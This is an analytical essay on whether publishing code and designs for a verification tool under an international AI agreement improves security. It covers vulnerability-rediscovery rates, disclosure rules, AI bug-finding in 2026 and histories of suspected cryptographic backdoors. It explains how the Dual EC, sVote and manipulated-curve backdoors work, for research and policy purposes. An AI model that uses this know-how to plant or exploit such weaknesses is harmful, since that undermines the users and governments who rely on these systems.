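The best-known measurement of how often different people find the same vulnerability comes from *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), a RAND Corporation study. It used records of more than 200 vulnerabilities that a private group had found and kept between 2002 and 2016, together with the code to exploit them. In a typical year, other people found and disclosed about 5.7% of the stockpile. The figure was under 1% over 90 days and 40% over the whole 14 years. Exploits lasted 6.9 years on average,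 though a quarter lasted no more than a year and a half. Ablon and Bogart found no significant difference between open-source and closed-source programs, but they had too few cases to rule one out.

Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris (2017), in *Taking Stock*, found higher rates by counting how often different people reported the same vulnerability to a program's developers. Of 2,679 serious vulnerabilities, 12.7% had at least one duplicate report. The rate was 10.8% for Chrome, 14% for Firefox and 21.9% for Android. It was only 3.5% for OpenSSL, a widely used cryptographic library, but that figure is based on two duplicates among 57 vulnerabilities, and the project kept incomplete records. The records don't list OpenSSL's most notorious flaw, Heartbleed, as a duplicate, even though two teams found it within days of each other after it had gone unnoticed for about two years.

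The two studies measure different things. People stop reporting a flaw once the developers have fixed it, so Herr and colleagues could count duplicates only during a short period, which may make their rates too low. The flaws in RAND's collection stayed secret for years, but RAND learned of a rediscovery only when somebody made the flaw public. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* points out that critics of government secrecy worry more about a rival intelligence agency finding the same flaw and also keeping it secret, which neither study could observe.

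Both studies also looked mainly at large programs, in which two capable teams can easily find different flaws. Their findings should overlap more in a small verification tool that several governments search line by line. If they don't, the case for publication is weaker, because a government that found a flaw could keep it secret with little fear that the public auditors would find it too.

A simple calculation shows why overlap matters when both countries rely on the same program. Suppose one of them finds a flaw. Keeping quiet brings it a gain $G$ from cheating, but it suffers a loss $L$ if the rival has found the flaw too and uses it. If the chance of that is $r$, then silence pays when

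$G > rL$

If $r$ is RAND's yearly rate of 5.7%, a self-interested government would report the flaw only if the loss were more than 17 times the gain. If $r$ were 50%, the loss would only have to be more than twice the gain. More overlap between the two sides' searches therefore makes honest reporting more attractive.

### What governments must report

The United States decides case by case which vulnerabilities to reveal. Under the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, which Herr and colleagues describe, several agencies jointly weigh whether to tell a program's developer about a flaw or keep it for the government's use. A main consideration is how likely someone else is to find the flaw and use it against Americans. The rules, which the White House published in November 2017, favour disclosure in most cases but let agencies withhold a flaw for intelligence, military or law-enforcement purposes.

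A Chinese regulation that took effect on 1 September 2021 requires a company that makes network products to report any vulnerability in them to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days of learning about it. This can be well before the company has a fix. The regulation also bars people who find a flaw from sharing unpublished details with foreign organisations or individuals other than the product's maker.

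If these rules covered a verification device, the Chinese state would learn of flaws in any device that a Chinese company maintained, possibly before the American side did. The rules would also forbid Chinese researchers to send findings to an independent audit body abroad, unless that body counted as the device's maker. An agreement could solve both problems by exempting the device from the regulation, or by making a joint body its official maintainer and giving both governments every report at the same time. The American process would need an exemption as well, because it lets agencies keep secret the kind of flaw that an auditor is supposed to report.

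A duty to disclose flaws is hard to enforce, because nobody can inspect what a government's hackers know. But under such a duty, a country that auditors caught exploiting a flaw could no longer say it had merely taken advantage of someone else's mistake, because keeping the flaw secret would itself break the agreement.

Hashes could help an honest auditor prove when it found something. Anthropic (2026) publishes a hash of each vulnerability report that it has sent or plans to send to developers, and reveals the details later so that anyone can check them against the hash. An auditor of a verification tool could do the same, and the tool's maintainer couldn't then deny having been warned. But a government that wanted to keep a flaw for itself would not publish a hash.

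Deadlines make it harder for maintainers to ignore reports. By convention, researchers give developers 90 days' notice before publishing. Anderson says that little may get done without the threat of publication, but that the threat doesn't always work. His team gave notice to one company, which spent the entire period arguing over which department was to blame.

Bounties work on people who are free to sell their findings. Härtig and colleagues suggest that payments could turn some attackers into defenders, leaving fewer attackers and more defenders. But Herr and colleagues warn that malicious buyers almost always offer more than the developers, sometimes much more. A government wanting to fake compliance with an AI agreement could outbid nearly any bounty, and its own employees probably couldn't accept one. Bounties for a verification tool would therefore mostly attract people outside such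 governments.

### AI as an auditor

In 2026, AI systems made careful readers far less scarce than much of the argument about "many eyes" assumes. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, said in an April report by Michigan Public (2026) that language models had become better than humans at finding bugs.

That month, Anthropic began giving selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model kept from the public because nobody had adequate safeguards against its misuse. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that by 22 May the company and about 50 partners had used it to find more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities. Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in a single version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found two Firefox versions earlier with an older model.

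Anthropic also used its models to search open-source software directly. By 2 November, they had produced 37,966 possible vulnerabilities. Outside security firms had checked 6,376 of these and confirmed 94%. Repairs came much more slowly, as a comparison with the May figures that Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, copied to a security mailing list shows:

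| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities reported to developers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Open-source projects affected | 281 | 680 |
| Vulnerabilities known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Share patched | 6% | 12% |

The share is low partly because many reports were recent and some developers fix flaws without announcing it. More than 3,000 of the reports also went out without an outside check, so some may have been false alarms. In June, the security expert Bruce Schneier called the data "fishy" in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026) and complained that the company had withheld the details. By November, the dashboard named many of the flaws, including some in Linux and the cryptographic libraries OpenSSL and wolfSSL.

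The flaws in cryptographic libraries matter most for verification. One in wolfSSL, since fixed, would have let an attacker forge the digital certificates that prove a website's identity. A verification device would probably rely on a similar library to sign its reports. Auditors would have to search that library's code as well as the device's own program, even though the program itself might be short and well written.

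Because repairs are in short supply, Anderson's condition that engineers fix flaws at once is not met. When AI finds flaws faster than people can repair them, attackers can find a growing number of unpatched flaws in published code. Anthropic says that a serious bug takes two weeks to patch on average and that some volunteer developers have asked it to slow down. Paid teams seem to keep up better. Companies using another Anthropic model on their own code patched more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks, which Anthropic says was largely because they didn't depend on volunteers. Governments could pay for such a team to maintain a verification tool, but the team's patches would still have to wait for both sides' approval.

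Even the patches can help attackers, who can compare the old code with the new to find the flaw. Karan Saini, research manager at the advocacy group OpenUK, describes private clearing houses that collect flaws found by AI and give repairs to paying members before the public hears of them. The companies behind these clearing houses argue that attackers can turn a published patch into a working attack within hours. A verification tool has few users, so it could use a similar arrangement without leaving many people exposed. Both governments would need to receive the repair at the same time and agree on when to publish it.

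### Projects that closed their doors

Some organisations responded to AI by hiding their code. The scheduling company Cal.com stopped publishing the code for its main program in April 2026, after five years as open source, but kept a separate open version for hobbyists. Bailey Pumfleet wrote in *Cal.com is going closed source. Here's why* that publishing code was like giving attackers "the blueprints to the vault", now that AI could scan all of it. The discussion-forum maker Discourse (2026) replied that it would stay open source.

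Britain's public sector split over whether to publish code. NHS England told staff to make all code private by default from 11 May, according to Digital Health News' *NHSE to move away from open source over AI security concerns* (2026). The trade journal HSJ reported that researchers with access to Mythos had warned the health service about flaws in software it used. One of them, Vlad-Stefan Harbuz, said that restricting access to the code would not improve security. Three days after the NHS deadline, the Government Digital Service told public bodies that openness should "remain the default posture", according to The Stack's *UK gov tells public sector to keep publishing code*. The government guidance, *AI, open code and vulnerability risk in the public sector*, assumes that teams won't treat hidden source code as a main defence and will keep passwords and keys out of the code, in line with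 Kerckhoffs's principle.

These decisions don't settle the matter for verification tools. Cal.com protects its customers' data from strangers, who have no right to see its code and whose audits it doesn't need. In a verification agreement, the supplier has to convince a distrustful government that the code is safe, which is harder if the code is closed.

AI has also made bounties harder to run. The developers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, ended their bounty programme in January 2026. *Curl Bug Bounty Shutdown and the Open-Source Incidents* (Wondrasek, 2026) reports that the programme had paid more than $100,000 for 87 confirmed vulnerabilities in six and a half years, but that a flood of AI-generated reports had made sorting them unsustainable. Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* (2026) describes similar complaints elsewhere, although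 it also mentions an AI agent that found three real flaws in OpenSSL. Curl paid an average of a little over $1,000 per flaw, so the payments probably cost less than reading the submissions. A bounty for a verification tool would need a budget for that reading, or someone could bury a genuine warning under thousands of false ones.

### How much harder is a closed program for AI?

If AI could analyse machine instructions as easily as source code, λ would be 1 and withholding a program's source would gain nothing. AI can't do that yet, but in tests so far it has done a good deal without the source.

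Columbia DAPLab's *SRE-Bench* explains that such tests are easy to get wrong, because a model may recognise a compiled program whose source code it saw in training. To avoid this, experts spent more than 5,000 hours writing 19 private programs. In Promptfoo's *Agentic Binary Reverse-Engineering Capability Gaps*, two models worked only from compiled programs, with at most six hours per attempt. GPT-5.6-sol fully solved 31.5% of the tasks that could be graded, and Claude Opus 5 solved 12.5%. The developers of both models have since released stronger ones.

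A test by the software company Quesma is closer to the problem of a dishonest supplier. Its staff hid backdoors in large compiled programs and asked AI systems to find them. *Can AI find backdoors in raw machine code?* reports that Claude Opus 4.6 detected 49% of them, compared with 37% for its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.5. Inspectors and attackers could both use this ability to search a device whose source code they had never seen.

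None of these tests measures λ directly, because that would require giving the same model the same program with and without its source code. According to Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, language models do best on material that resembles their training data, including widely used open-source programs. A new verification tool with unusual hardware might therefore be harder for them than Firefox, even if its source were public. A clean AI scan of such a tool may be weaker evidence of security than a clean scan of a browser.

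In the example of three flaws and 10 attackers, the attackers succeed 26% of the time with published code and 6% of the time with closed code if λ is 5. If better AI lowered λ to 1.5, they would succeed 18% of the time with closed code, and secrecy would have lost most of its value. But better AI also makes every attacker more capable. If it raised each attacker's chance of finding a given flaw in published code from 1% to 5%, their combined success rate would be about 80%. With closed code and the same fivefold increase, it would be 26% if λ were still 5. Secrecy can therefore still protect a program with many unrepaired flaws, even against very capable attackers.

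For this reason, it matters more than it used to that the parties look for flaws before they publish the tool. They can run the best available AI systems on it in private, fix what they find, and then publish it for others to search before deployment. If both governments use similar AI, they are also more likely to find the same flaws. A government gains less by hiding a flaw that its rival has probably found too, so AI would make governments more willing to report what their audits find. The effect would be weaker if one government had a much better model, because it could expect to find flaws that the other had missed.

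## Has open scrutiny found planted weaknesses in cryptography?

Cryptographers have invited outsiders to attack their designs since the 1970s, so cryptography is the longest test of the argument for publication. Governments wrote or shaped many of the standards, which gave users abroad good reason to suspect planted weaknesses. Faulty software can still run a sound algorithm, but that is a separate problem.

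Much of the suspicion has centred on small tables and constants. A *cipher* mixes a message with a secret key, usually over several rounds. If every step were simple enough, an attacker could recover the key by solving a set of equations. Many designers therefore include an *S-box*, a lookup table that replaces each short group of bits with another in an irregular way. A reader can see every entry in a published S-box without knowing why the designer chose those values.

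### DES and its unexplained tables

An IBM team developed the Data Encryption Standard (DES) around 1974 with advice from the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes for the US government. The government adopted DES in 1977 and published the whole algorithm, including its eight S-boxes. It did not explain why the S-boxes' contents were chosen, and many people suspected a trap door.

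Seventeen years later, IBM team member Coppersmith (1994) explained in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* that the team already knew about differential cryptanalysis in 1974. In this technique, an attacker obtains the encryptions of pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way, then deduces parts of the key from how the difference spreads through the rounds. IBM had designed the S-boxes to resist it. After talks with the NSA, the team kept its design criteria secret, because publishing them would have revealed a powerful technique that other countries didn't seem to have.

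Eli Biham and Adi Shamir rediscovered the technique, differential cryptanalysis, and published it from 1990. The S-boxes had made DES stronger against it. Their attack on DES needed about 160 trillion messages chosen by the attacker and encrypted on the victim's own machine, so it was useless in practice.

The real weakness in DES was its short key, which was public knowledge. According to an encyclopedia article in the offline library SolarSPELL, the NSA tried to persuade IBM to shorten the key from 64 bits to 48, and they compromised on 56. Each bit removed halves the number of possible keys, so an attacker had 256 times fewer keys to try than with 64 bits. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman warned in 1977 that a rich government could build a machine to try every key. People went on using DES for another two decades, and in 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil-liberties group,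 built a machine that found a key in 56 hours.

Publication therefore exposed the short key at once but could not show that the S-boxes were free of planted weaknesses. IBM had an honest reason for its silence, but outsiders couldn't tell that it was honest. A government that supplies a verification tool may face the same problem if explaining a design choice would reveal how its intelligence agencies attack such devices.

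### AES, an open competition

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) replaced DES through an open competition that began in 1997. Fifteen designs from several countries entered, and the competitors had a strong incentive to look for flaws in one another's work. In 2000, NIST chose a design by two Belgians, Joan Daemen and Vincent Rijmen, which became the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES).

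The French cryptographer Léo Perrin thinks AES earned its reputation through the analysis it received before standardisation and its designers' careful explanation. Perrin (2020) points out in *On the S-Box of Streebog and Kuznyechik* that the AES S-box comes from a short mathematical formula, which the designers chose because it has the best known resistance to two standard attacks. Anyone can recompute the S-box from the formula, so the designers had little room to choose its entries for a hidden purpose.

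AES is good evidence that an open process can win trust across borders. It is weaker evidence on whether scrutiny catches backdoors, since nobody has found one in AES and there may never have been one.

### Dual EC, a generator with a possible skeleton key

In June 2006, only five years after standardising AES, NIST approved a suspicious algorithm called Dual_EC_DRBG, or Dual EC. It was one of four *pseudorandom number generators* NIST approved that month. These generators stretch a small amount of true randomness into a long series of numbers, and computers usually rely on them for the unpredictable numbers that encryption keys need.

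Dual EC keeps a secret number, $s$, which it uses to compute an output and then the next secret. It does this with two fixed, public points, $P$ and $Q$, on an elliptic curve, which is a curve whose points can be added together by a special rule. Multiplying $Q$ by $s$ means adding $Q$ to itself until there are $s$ copies. The generator outputs most of the digits of one coordinate of $sQ$, and takes its next secret from $sP$. Suppose that whoever chose the points knows a number $d$ for which $P = dQ$. Then

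$d(sQ) = s(dQ) = sP$

Anyone who knows $d$ can multiply an output by it to get the next secret, and then predict every number that follows. To illustrate with ordinary numbers, suppose $Q$ is 5 and $d$ is 3, so $P$ is 15. If $s$ is 7, the output is 7 × 5 = 35 and the next secret is 7 × 15 = 105, which an attacker can get by multiplying 35 by 3. Here, anyone could find $d$ by dividing 15 by 5, but nobody knows a practical way to do the equivalent with points on a well-chosen curve. The generator withholds 16 bits of each output, so the attacker has to try up to 65,536 possibilities, which is little work for a computer.

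Publishing $P$ and $Q$ therefore let everyone see that a skeleton key could exist, but not whether anyone had it. Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen (2015) report in *Dual EC* that John Kelsey of NIST asked in October 2004 where $Q$ came from. Don Johnson, who had presented the algorithm at a NIST workshop, replied that it was in essence the public counterpart of a random private key. He added that the NSA had vetoed a more transparent way of generating it and that he wasn't allowed to discuss the idea publicly. Two Certicom employees had discovered the attack by January 2005. They apparently didn't tell the American committee drafting the standard, although Certicom later sought patents on exploiting the weakness and on avoiding it.

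Niels Ferguson of Microsoft reported the problem to that committee in 2005. In 2006, other researchers showed that Dual EC's outputs were not properly random. A March 2007 revision of the standard made the backdoor easier to use, according to Project Bullrun's *Dual EC DRBG*. Ferguson and Dan Shumow announced the problem at a conference that August. NIST told Bruce Schneier that it had no evidence that anyone had the secret numbers, and left Dual EC in the standard.

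Cryptographers assumed that nobody would use the algorithm after such a warning. In September 2013, newspapers reported on NSA documents leaked by Edward Snowden that appeared to confirm that the agency had engineered the weakness. NIST's public list of approved products contained dozens of software libraries with Dual EC. One of them, from the security company RSA, used it by default, and Reuters reported that the NSA had paid RSA $10 million under the deal that set this default.

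NIST acted only after that, issuing a revised draft in April 2014. NIST's *Random Bit Generation* confirms that the November 2014 version no longer contained the algorithm. NIST completed the removal in 2015, nearly eight years after the public warning. It also reviewed how it develops cryptographic standards.

Readers of the design had found the weakness years earlier. NIST failed to act on it because it wanted proof that someone held the key, which no one could get from the design. Aarne and Petrie's rule would have avoided this mistake by letting partners reject any design choice that its maker can't justify. NIST could easily have replaced $Q$ by generating a new one with a public method.

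### TETRA, where nobody could look

TETRA is a radio system used by police and emergency services in more than 100 countries. The European standards body ETSI published the system's main standard in 1995 but showed the ciphers only to manufacturers and others who signed confidentiality agreements. Researchers at the Dutch company Midnight Blue extracted the ciphers from a radio. In July 2023, they announced that one cipher, TEA1, contains an undisclosed step that shrinks its 80-bit key to 32 bits. This cuts the number of possible keys from about a trillion trillion to about four billion, few enough for an ordinary computer to search in minutes.

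ETSI denied that this was a backdoor and said that export controls had determined the cipher's strength. Either way, somebody had weakened TEA1 on purpose, and many users didn't know. Later in 2023, ETSI decided to publish the ciphers.

DES and TEA1 both had keys shorter than many users would have wanted. Outsiders could see the length of the DES key on the day the cipher was published, but the shortening of the TEA1 key stayed out of public view for 28 years.

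### ZUC, a Chinese cipher in everyone's standard

The mobile-phone industry has already done something close to what a verification agreement would require. In May 2009, 3GPP, the partnership that writes mobile standards, decided that 4G networks needed a third set of security algorithms. According to ETSI's *Specification of the 3GPP Confidentiality and Integrity Algorithms 128-EEA3 & 128-EIA3* (2011), the reason was that China would permit the use of algorithms designed in China. Researchers at the Chinese Academy of Sciences built the new set around a cipher called ZUC.

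ETSI's expert group required a wide security margin and a clear reason for every component, as well as the absence of a practical attack. The reasons for a few components weren't clear, so the group questioned the designers and added fuller explanations to its report. The group and two paid academic teams examined the algorithms before anyone else saw them. Public review followed, with a workshop in Beijing in December 2010.

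By the end of that month, outsiders had found three problems. Hongjun Wu of Nanyang Technological University in Singapore found one in the procedure that prepares the cipher for each message. ZUC does part of this work *modulo* $2^{31}-1$, so $2^{31}-1$ counts as zero, as 12 does on a clock. It then combined pairs of numbers with an operation called XOR, which writes a 1 wherever their bits differ and a 0 wherever they match.

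Combining the two kinds of arithmetic can make different numbers equal, as a three-bit version shows. The numbers 5 (101 in binary) and 2 (010) are different modulo 7. XOR with 5 turns them into 000 and 111. But 111 is 7, which counts as zero modulo 7, so both results are the same.

In the full cipher, this meant that two different starting values could produce the same *keystream*, the series of bits that hides a message. An eavesdropper with two messages hidden by the same keystream can cancel out the keystream and compare the messages directly. Wu, Huang and colleagues (2012) calculate in *Differential Attacks Against Stream Cipher ZUC* that about one key in 43,000 was vulnerable to their quicker method, which needed about 10,000 pairs of starting values to detect such a key. A slower method worked against every key but needed about $2^{54}$ starting values.

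Bing Sun and colleagues found another way the preparation could lose information about the key. A French team found a flaw that let an attacker forge the tag that shows whether a message has been altered. The XOR step and the forgery flaw were both in the version that the two paid teams examined. A later change introduced the flaw that Sun's team found. The change was meant to protect ZUC from an attack that a student was investigating, but that attack turned out to rest on a false assumption, so the change was unnecessary.

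The designers fixed all three problems, adopting Wu and colleagues' suggestion for the XOR step. ETSI insisted on about six more months of public evaluation and another workshop in Beijing. This time, researchers found only that some versions might leak a few bits of the key to an attacker who timed them, and ETSI supplied safer sample code. 3GPP's security group then accepted the algorithms. ETSI thanked the outsiders for finding the problems before anyone had built the algorithms into phones or network equipment.

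This is the most encouraging case for rivals who want to publish a verification tool. Chinese designers explained their choices, foreigners publicly attacked the cipher, and everyone got a better cipher as a result. The outsiders also found flaws that paid experts had missed, which suggests that a few good auditors are not enough.

Nothing suggests that the designers planted the flaws, however, so ZUC is better evidence that open scrutiny catches mistakes than that it catches backdoors. The mobile operators also had an easier decision than two governments using a verification device would, because they added ZUC alongside two existing sets of algorithms, and a network outside China could use one of the others. The two governments would both have to believe the same result.

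Researchers have continued to test the ZUC family. In *New Cryptanalysis of ZUC-256 Initialization Using Modular Differences*, Liu, Meier and colleagues (2021) studied ZUC-256, a successor intended for 5G, and judged that its initialization procedure provides only "marginal security".

### The hidden structure in Russia's S-box

Russia standardised the hash function Streebog in 2012 and the cipher Kuznyechik in 2015. Both use the same S-box, a list of 256 numbers. The designers published the list but didn't explain how they had made it. In a 2013 talk, one designer, Vasily Shishkin, favoured choosing S-boxes by random search, because random lists lack a mathematical structure that attackers might use.

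The S-box used in Streebog and Kuznyechik has a hidden structure. Biryukov, Perrin and Udovenko (2015), in *The Secret Structure of the S-Box of Streebog, Kuznechik and Stribob*, found a way to build the table from smaller parts, though the choice of parts made little cryptographic sense. Perrin and Udovenko later found a second, quite different construction. Perrin (2019), in *Partitions in the S-Box of Streebog and Kuznyechik*, then found a much simpler one that explained both. He called tables of this type TKlogs, after the Russian committee TK 26 and the logarithms the tables contain.

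There are about $2^{1684}$ ways to arrange the 256 numbers, and only about $2^{82.6}$ of these are TKlogs. The chance that one random table is a TKlog is therefore about

$\frac{2^{82.6}}{2^{1684}} \approx 2^{-1601}$

Perrin compares this to winning the French lottery 66 times in a row.

The designers stood by their account in *A Memo on Kuznyechik S-Box* (Shishkin and Marshalko, 2018), writing that a pseudorandom search had produced the table in 2007. They listed five properties they had looked for and said they had enforced no secret structure. Russian delegates to the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) later argued that structure appears naturally when a search has strict security requirements, and that every S-box has some structure if one looks hard enough.

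The first argument fails whatever the requirements were. If the designers examined $N$ random tables, the chance that even one was a TKlog was at most $N \times 2^{-1601}$. Even for an enormous search of $2^{80}$ tables, that is at most $2^{-1521}$. The second argument is reasonable in general, because people who search for patterns will find some by accident, but accident is far too unlikely here. Even if a billion other families of tables, each as small as the TKlogs, would have looked just as suspicious, the chance of hitting any of them in the same search would be only about $2^{-1491}$. Either the table didn't come from the search that the designers described, or they left out something essential.

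Perrin found no attack and says he doesn't know whether the hidden structure is a backdoor. He is worried because Arnaud Bannier showed that one type of backdoor needs an S-box that turns certain regular groups of inputs into similar groups of outputs. In the Russian S-box, only the groups of outputs have the required form. Another component of Streebog interacts with both the input and output groups in ways that Perrin could not fully explain.

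ISO had included Streebog in a standard in October 2018 and was about to add Kuznyechik to another. *Meeting Report for the Discussion on Kuznyechik and Streebog* (Yoshida and Hammell, 2019) records an argument about the two algorithms in April 2019. Delegates from Denmark, Austria, Britain, France and Germany asked for an explanation or more information, and the United States wanted more study. Shishkin replied that Russia used the algorithms to protect its own classified information, so planting a vulnerability in them would be "dumb". The cryptographer Tanja Lange pointed out that the United States had also recommended Dual EC for government use.

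The Russian delegates also complained of a double standard, because ISO's standards still contained SHA-1, a hash function that researchers had actually broken. They had a point about consistency, but users can avoid a known weakness or judge how much it matters to them. They can't do either with a weakness that only the designer may know about.

The committee asked for the code that generated the table, and the designers said they had lost it. ISO cancelled the project in October 2019, according to Orr Dunkelman, an Israeli cryptographer who took part in the discussions. The published amendment listed in DIN's *ISO/IEC 18033-3 AMD 1* (2021) covers only one cipher, China's SM4. Streebog remained an international standard, and the Russian committee, TC 26, still lists it as one.

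SM4 offers an unusually direct comparison with Kuznyechik because ISO had been considering both in the same project. According to Dunkelman's *Adventures in Cryptographic Standardization*, the Chinese were open about their design and supplied all their documents without being asked. Western experts might be expected to distrust both governments, but the committee accepted SM4, the cipher whose designers had explained it. One pair of ciphers can't prove that the explanation made the difference, especially since researchers had studied SM4 more.

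### Simon and Speck, and the price of an old backdoor

In 2013, the NSA published Simon and Speck, two families of ciphers for small devices, and in 2014 the United States proposed them to ISO. The specifications were complete and outside researchers analysed them at length, but the NSA didn't explain its own security analysis.

The NSA's history with Dual EC counted against it. Participants recalled that at a 2015 meeting, an NSA expert called Dual EC the elephant in the room and said that the agency had apologised and it was time to move on. When other experts asked for a design rationale, the NSA first said that providing one wasn't the designers' job, then issued one in 2017 that relied largely on other people's published work.

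That document made the dispute worse. A cipher's *security margin* is the share of its rounds that the best known attack can't reach. The NSA put the margin above 25% for every version. ISO's experts combined other figures from the same document and got between 12.5% and 28% for most versions of Simon, and at most 18% for Speck. The NSA replied that the experts had treated a cautious upper limit as an estimate, and it halved that figure. At a meeting, the NSA declined to say whether it had known in 2013 of all the attacks that academics later published, or whether it knew of others. In a written statement, it said it knew of no technique that would let anyone exploit either cipher.

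An ISO draft needs the support of about two thirds of the countries that vote for or against it. In early 2017, 15 countries voted in favour and 8 against, which at 65% was just short. A later draft passed by 15 to 7, but objections continued, and support slipped to 14 to 8 in the next ballot. At a meeting in Wuhan in April 2018, eight countries voted to cancel the project, four voted to continue and four abstained. The committee said its decision reflected only the level of confidence in the ciphers, not a judgement on their security.

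ISO rejected SIMON and SPECK only for its lightweight cipher standard. StandICT.eu's *Information security* shows that this standard contains three other designs. But NSA's *SIMON and SPECK New Publication Update* reports that ISO published both NSA ciphers in separate standards for radio tags in November 2018, seven months after the vote in Wuhan.

Nobody has found a backdoor in either cipher, so Dual EC may have kept two backdoor-free NSA designs from being accepted. This supports the idea that exposure deters governments from planting backdoors. The penalty was modest, though, and came years later in a different project.

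### What makes an explanation convincing?

In each of the disputed cases, outsiders could read the algorithm but didn't know the reasons for its design. Perrin names two prominent S-boxes whose designers never explained them: the Russian one and the one in Skipjack, the NSA cipher used in the Clipper chip. The US government at first showed Skipjack only to a small review panel. Unexplained designs make auditors suspicious and also slow them down. If designers list the attacks they have already ruled out, auditors can spend their time on new ones.

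A plausible explanation of how a standard's constants were chosen can also be dishonest. *How to manipulate curve standards* (Bernstein, Chou and colleagues, 2014) analyses an attacker who chooses the constants for an elliptic curve and knows of a weakness that others don't. How hard the attack is depends on what justifications the public will accept. Suppose one curve in a million has the secret weakness. If the public accepts only one method of generating the constants, the attacker has a one-in-a-million chance of getting a weak curve. If it would accept any of a million natural-sounding methods, the attacker can try them all in private and has about a 63% chance of finding at least one that gives a weak curve. The attacker then publishes that method without mentioning the others.

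When a constant can be random, rivals can choose it together, which is better than relying on one side's explanation. Each side picks a random number and publishes its hash. Once both hashes are public, the two sides reveal their numbers, combine them and derive the constant by a method they have already agreed. Neither side can steer the result, because each had to commit to a number before seeing the other's. If American and foreign experts had chosen $Q$ this way, they would have had no reason to wonder who knew $d$. The procedure doesn't help with choices that need engineering judgement, such as the number of rounds, so designers still have to give reasons for those.

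Even a well-explained design from an open process may not satisfy a rival. In August 2024, NIST published its first main standards for encryption and signatures meant to withstand quantum computers, after a public competition of almost eight years that included Chinese researchers. In February 2025, China's Institute of Commercial Cryptography Standards invited proposals from around the world for algorithms of its own. China could prefer other algorithms without finding a flaw in the American ones. It may distrust American standards, but it may also want to support its own industry or control its own infrastructure. A government might likewise decline an openly developed verification tool if it had no part in choosing the design. The example of ZUC suggests involving both sides before the design is finished.

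### What the record leaves out

| Case | What designers or officials withheld | What outsiders found | Time from release to public finding | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DES | Reasons for the S-boxes | A short key, but no trap door | Key length: at once; S-box criteria: 17 years | Wide use for two decades |
| AES | Nothing important | No backdoor | None found | Worldwide adoption |
| Dual EC | How the NSA chose $Q$ | A possible backdoor | 3 years after the first public draft | Removal only after the 2013 leaks |
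| TETRA (TEA1) | The cipher itself | A key secretly cut to 32 bits | 28 years | ETSI published the ciphers |
| ZUC | Nothing important | Three apparent mistakes | About 6 months | Repairs before deployment |
| Streebog and Kuznyechik | Origin of the S-box | A hidden structure, but no attack | 3 to 7 years | ISO kept Streebog and dropped Kuznyechik |
| Simon and Speck | The NSA's own security analysis | Disputed safety margins, but no backdoor | 4 years | ISO rejected them for one standard and accepted them for two others |

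Only Dual EC and TEA1 contain what looks like a deliberate weakness. Outsiders found the one in Dual EC, which was published, about nine times faster than the one in TEA1, which was secret. The comparison is rough because Dual EC's strange constant and TEA1's shortened key are different things to look for. A reader would probably have spotted the shortened key within days if TEA1 had been published.

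Nobody can calculate from these cases how often scrutiny catches a backdoor, because the table leaves out any that nobody has found. AES, ZUC or Simon could in principle contain one. The famous cases also attracted the most readers, so scrutiny might be less likely to catch a backdoor in an obscure verification tool.

Leaks offer a partial check on how often scrutiny finds backdoors, because they can reveal backdoors whether or not outsiders have noticed them. If the Snowden documents had identified 20 sabotaged standards and researchers had already warned about 15 of them, that would suggest a detection rate of around 75%. The New York Times described one such standard, Dual EC, and researchers had already warned about it. But one case is weak evidence of a high detection rate. Even if scrutiny caught only one planted weakness in five, there would be a 20% chance that researchers already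 knew about the one that leaked.

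## What happened when verification software was published?

A sound algorithm doesn't provide security if the program implements it incorrectly. Voting software is a good place to look for such mistakes because the organisers of an online election have much the same problem as the host of a data-centre device. They must convince voters and losing candidates that they counted every vote correctly, without revealing how anybody voted.

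### A proof that the operator could forge

Swiss Post, the national postal company, offered a voting system called sVote, which it bought from the software company Scytl. Four cantons had used version 1.0 since 2016. In 2018, Swiss Post proposed version 2.1, which cantons could open to all their voters. Swiss rules required public access to the source code of a system that size, so Swiss Post released the code in early 2019.

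One of the system's two kinds of check used a paper sheet, posted to each voter, with a secret code for every possible answer. After voting, the voter's screen showed the code for the answer that the system had recorded, so a hacked computer that changed the vote would show the wrong code.

The other check covered the count. Before anyone decrypted the votes, several servers in turn shuffled and re-encrypted them to break the link between voter and vote. Re-encryption made every vote look different, so comparing the encrypted lists would not have revealed whether a dishonest server had slipped in votes of its own. Each server therefore had to supply a *shuffle proof*, a mathematical demonstration that the votes coming out were the same ones that had gone in.

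A shuffle proof relies on *commitments*, which work like sealed envelopes: the server fixes a value now and can't change it later. For a single value $a$, the server picks a random number $r$ and publishes

$H^r G^a$

where $H$ and $G$ are public numbers and the arithmetic is modulo a large prime. The server can't find another value that fits the same commitment unless it knows how $G$ and $H$ are related. Suppose it knows a number $e$ for which $G = H^e$. The commitment is then $H^{r+ea}$, and any pair of numbers with the same total $r+ea$ will open it. If $e$ is 3, $r$ is 10 and $a$ is 5, the total is 25. The server can later claim that $a$ was 2 and $r$ was 19, because 19 + 3 × 2 is also 25.

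Lewis, Pereira and Teague (2019) reported in *Ceci n'est pas une preuve* that each Swiss server generated these public numbers itself by raising a known number to a random power. A cheat needed only these random powers to work out $e$, and the auditors could not check that the server had erased them. Dual EC had a similar weakness because there could be a secret relation between two of its public points.

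Lewis and colleagues found two ways to exploit the flaw. The first server in the sequence could replace votes if it had help from voters' hacked computers. The last server needed no such help, but it could add votes only for certain candidates, depending on which numbers the election used to represent them. The researchers published forged proofs so that anyone could run Swiss Post's own check and confirm that the forgeries passed.

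Thomas Haines in Norway and Rolf Haenni in Bern independently found the same flaw. That made three discoveries at about the same time, which is far more overlap than the 5.7% a year RAND measured for large programs, although this is only one flaw.

Lewis and colleagues saw no evidence "either way" on whether someone had planted the flaw. It looked to them like the work of well-meaning programmers who didn't fully understand a complicated method, but they pointed out that a saboteur would choose a flaw that looked like an accident.

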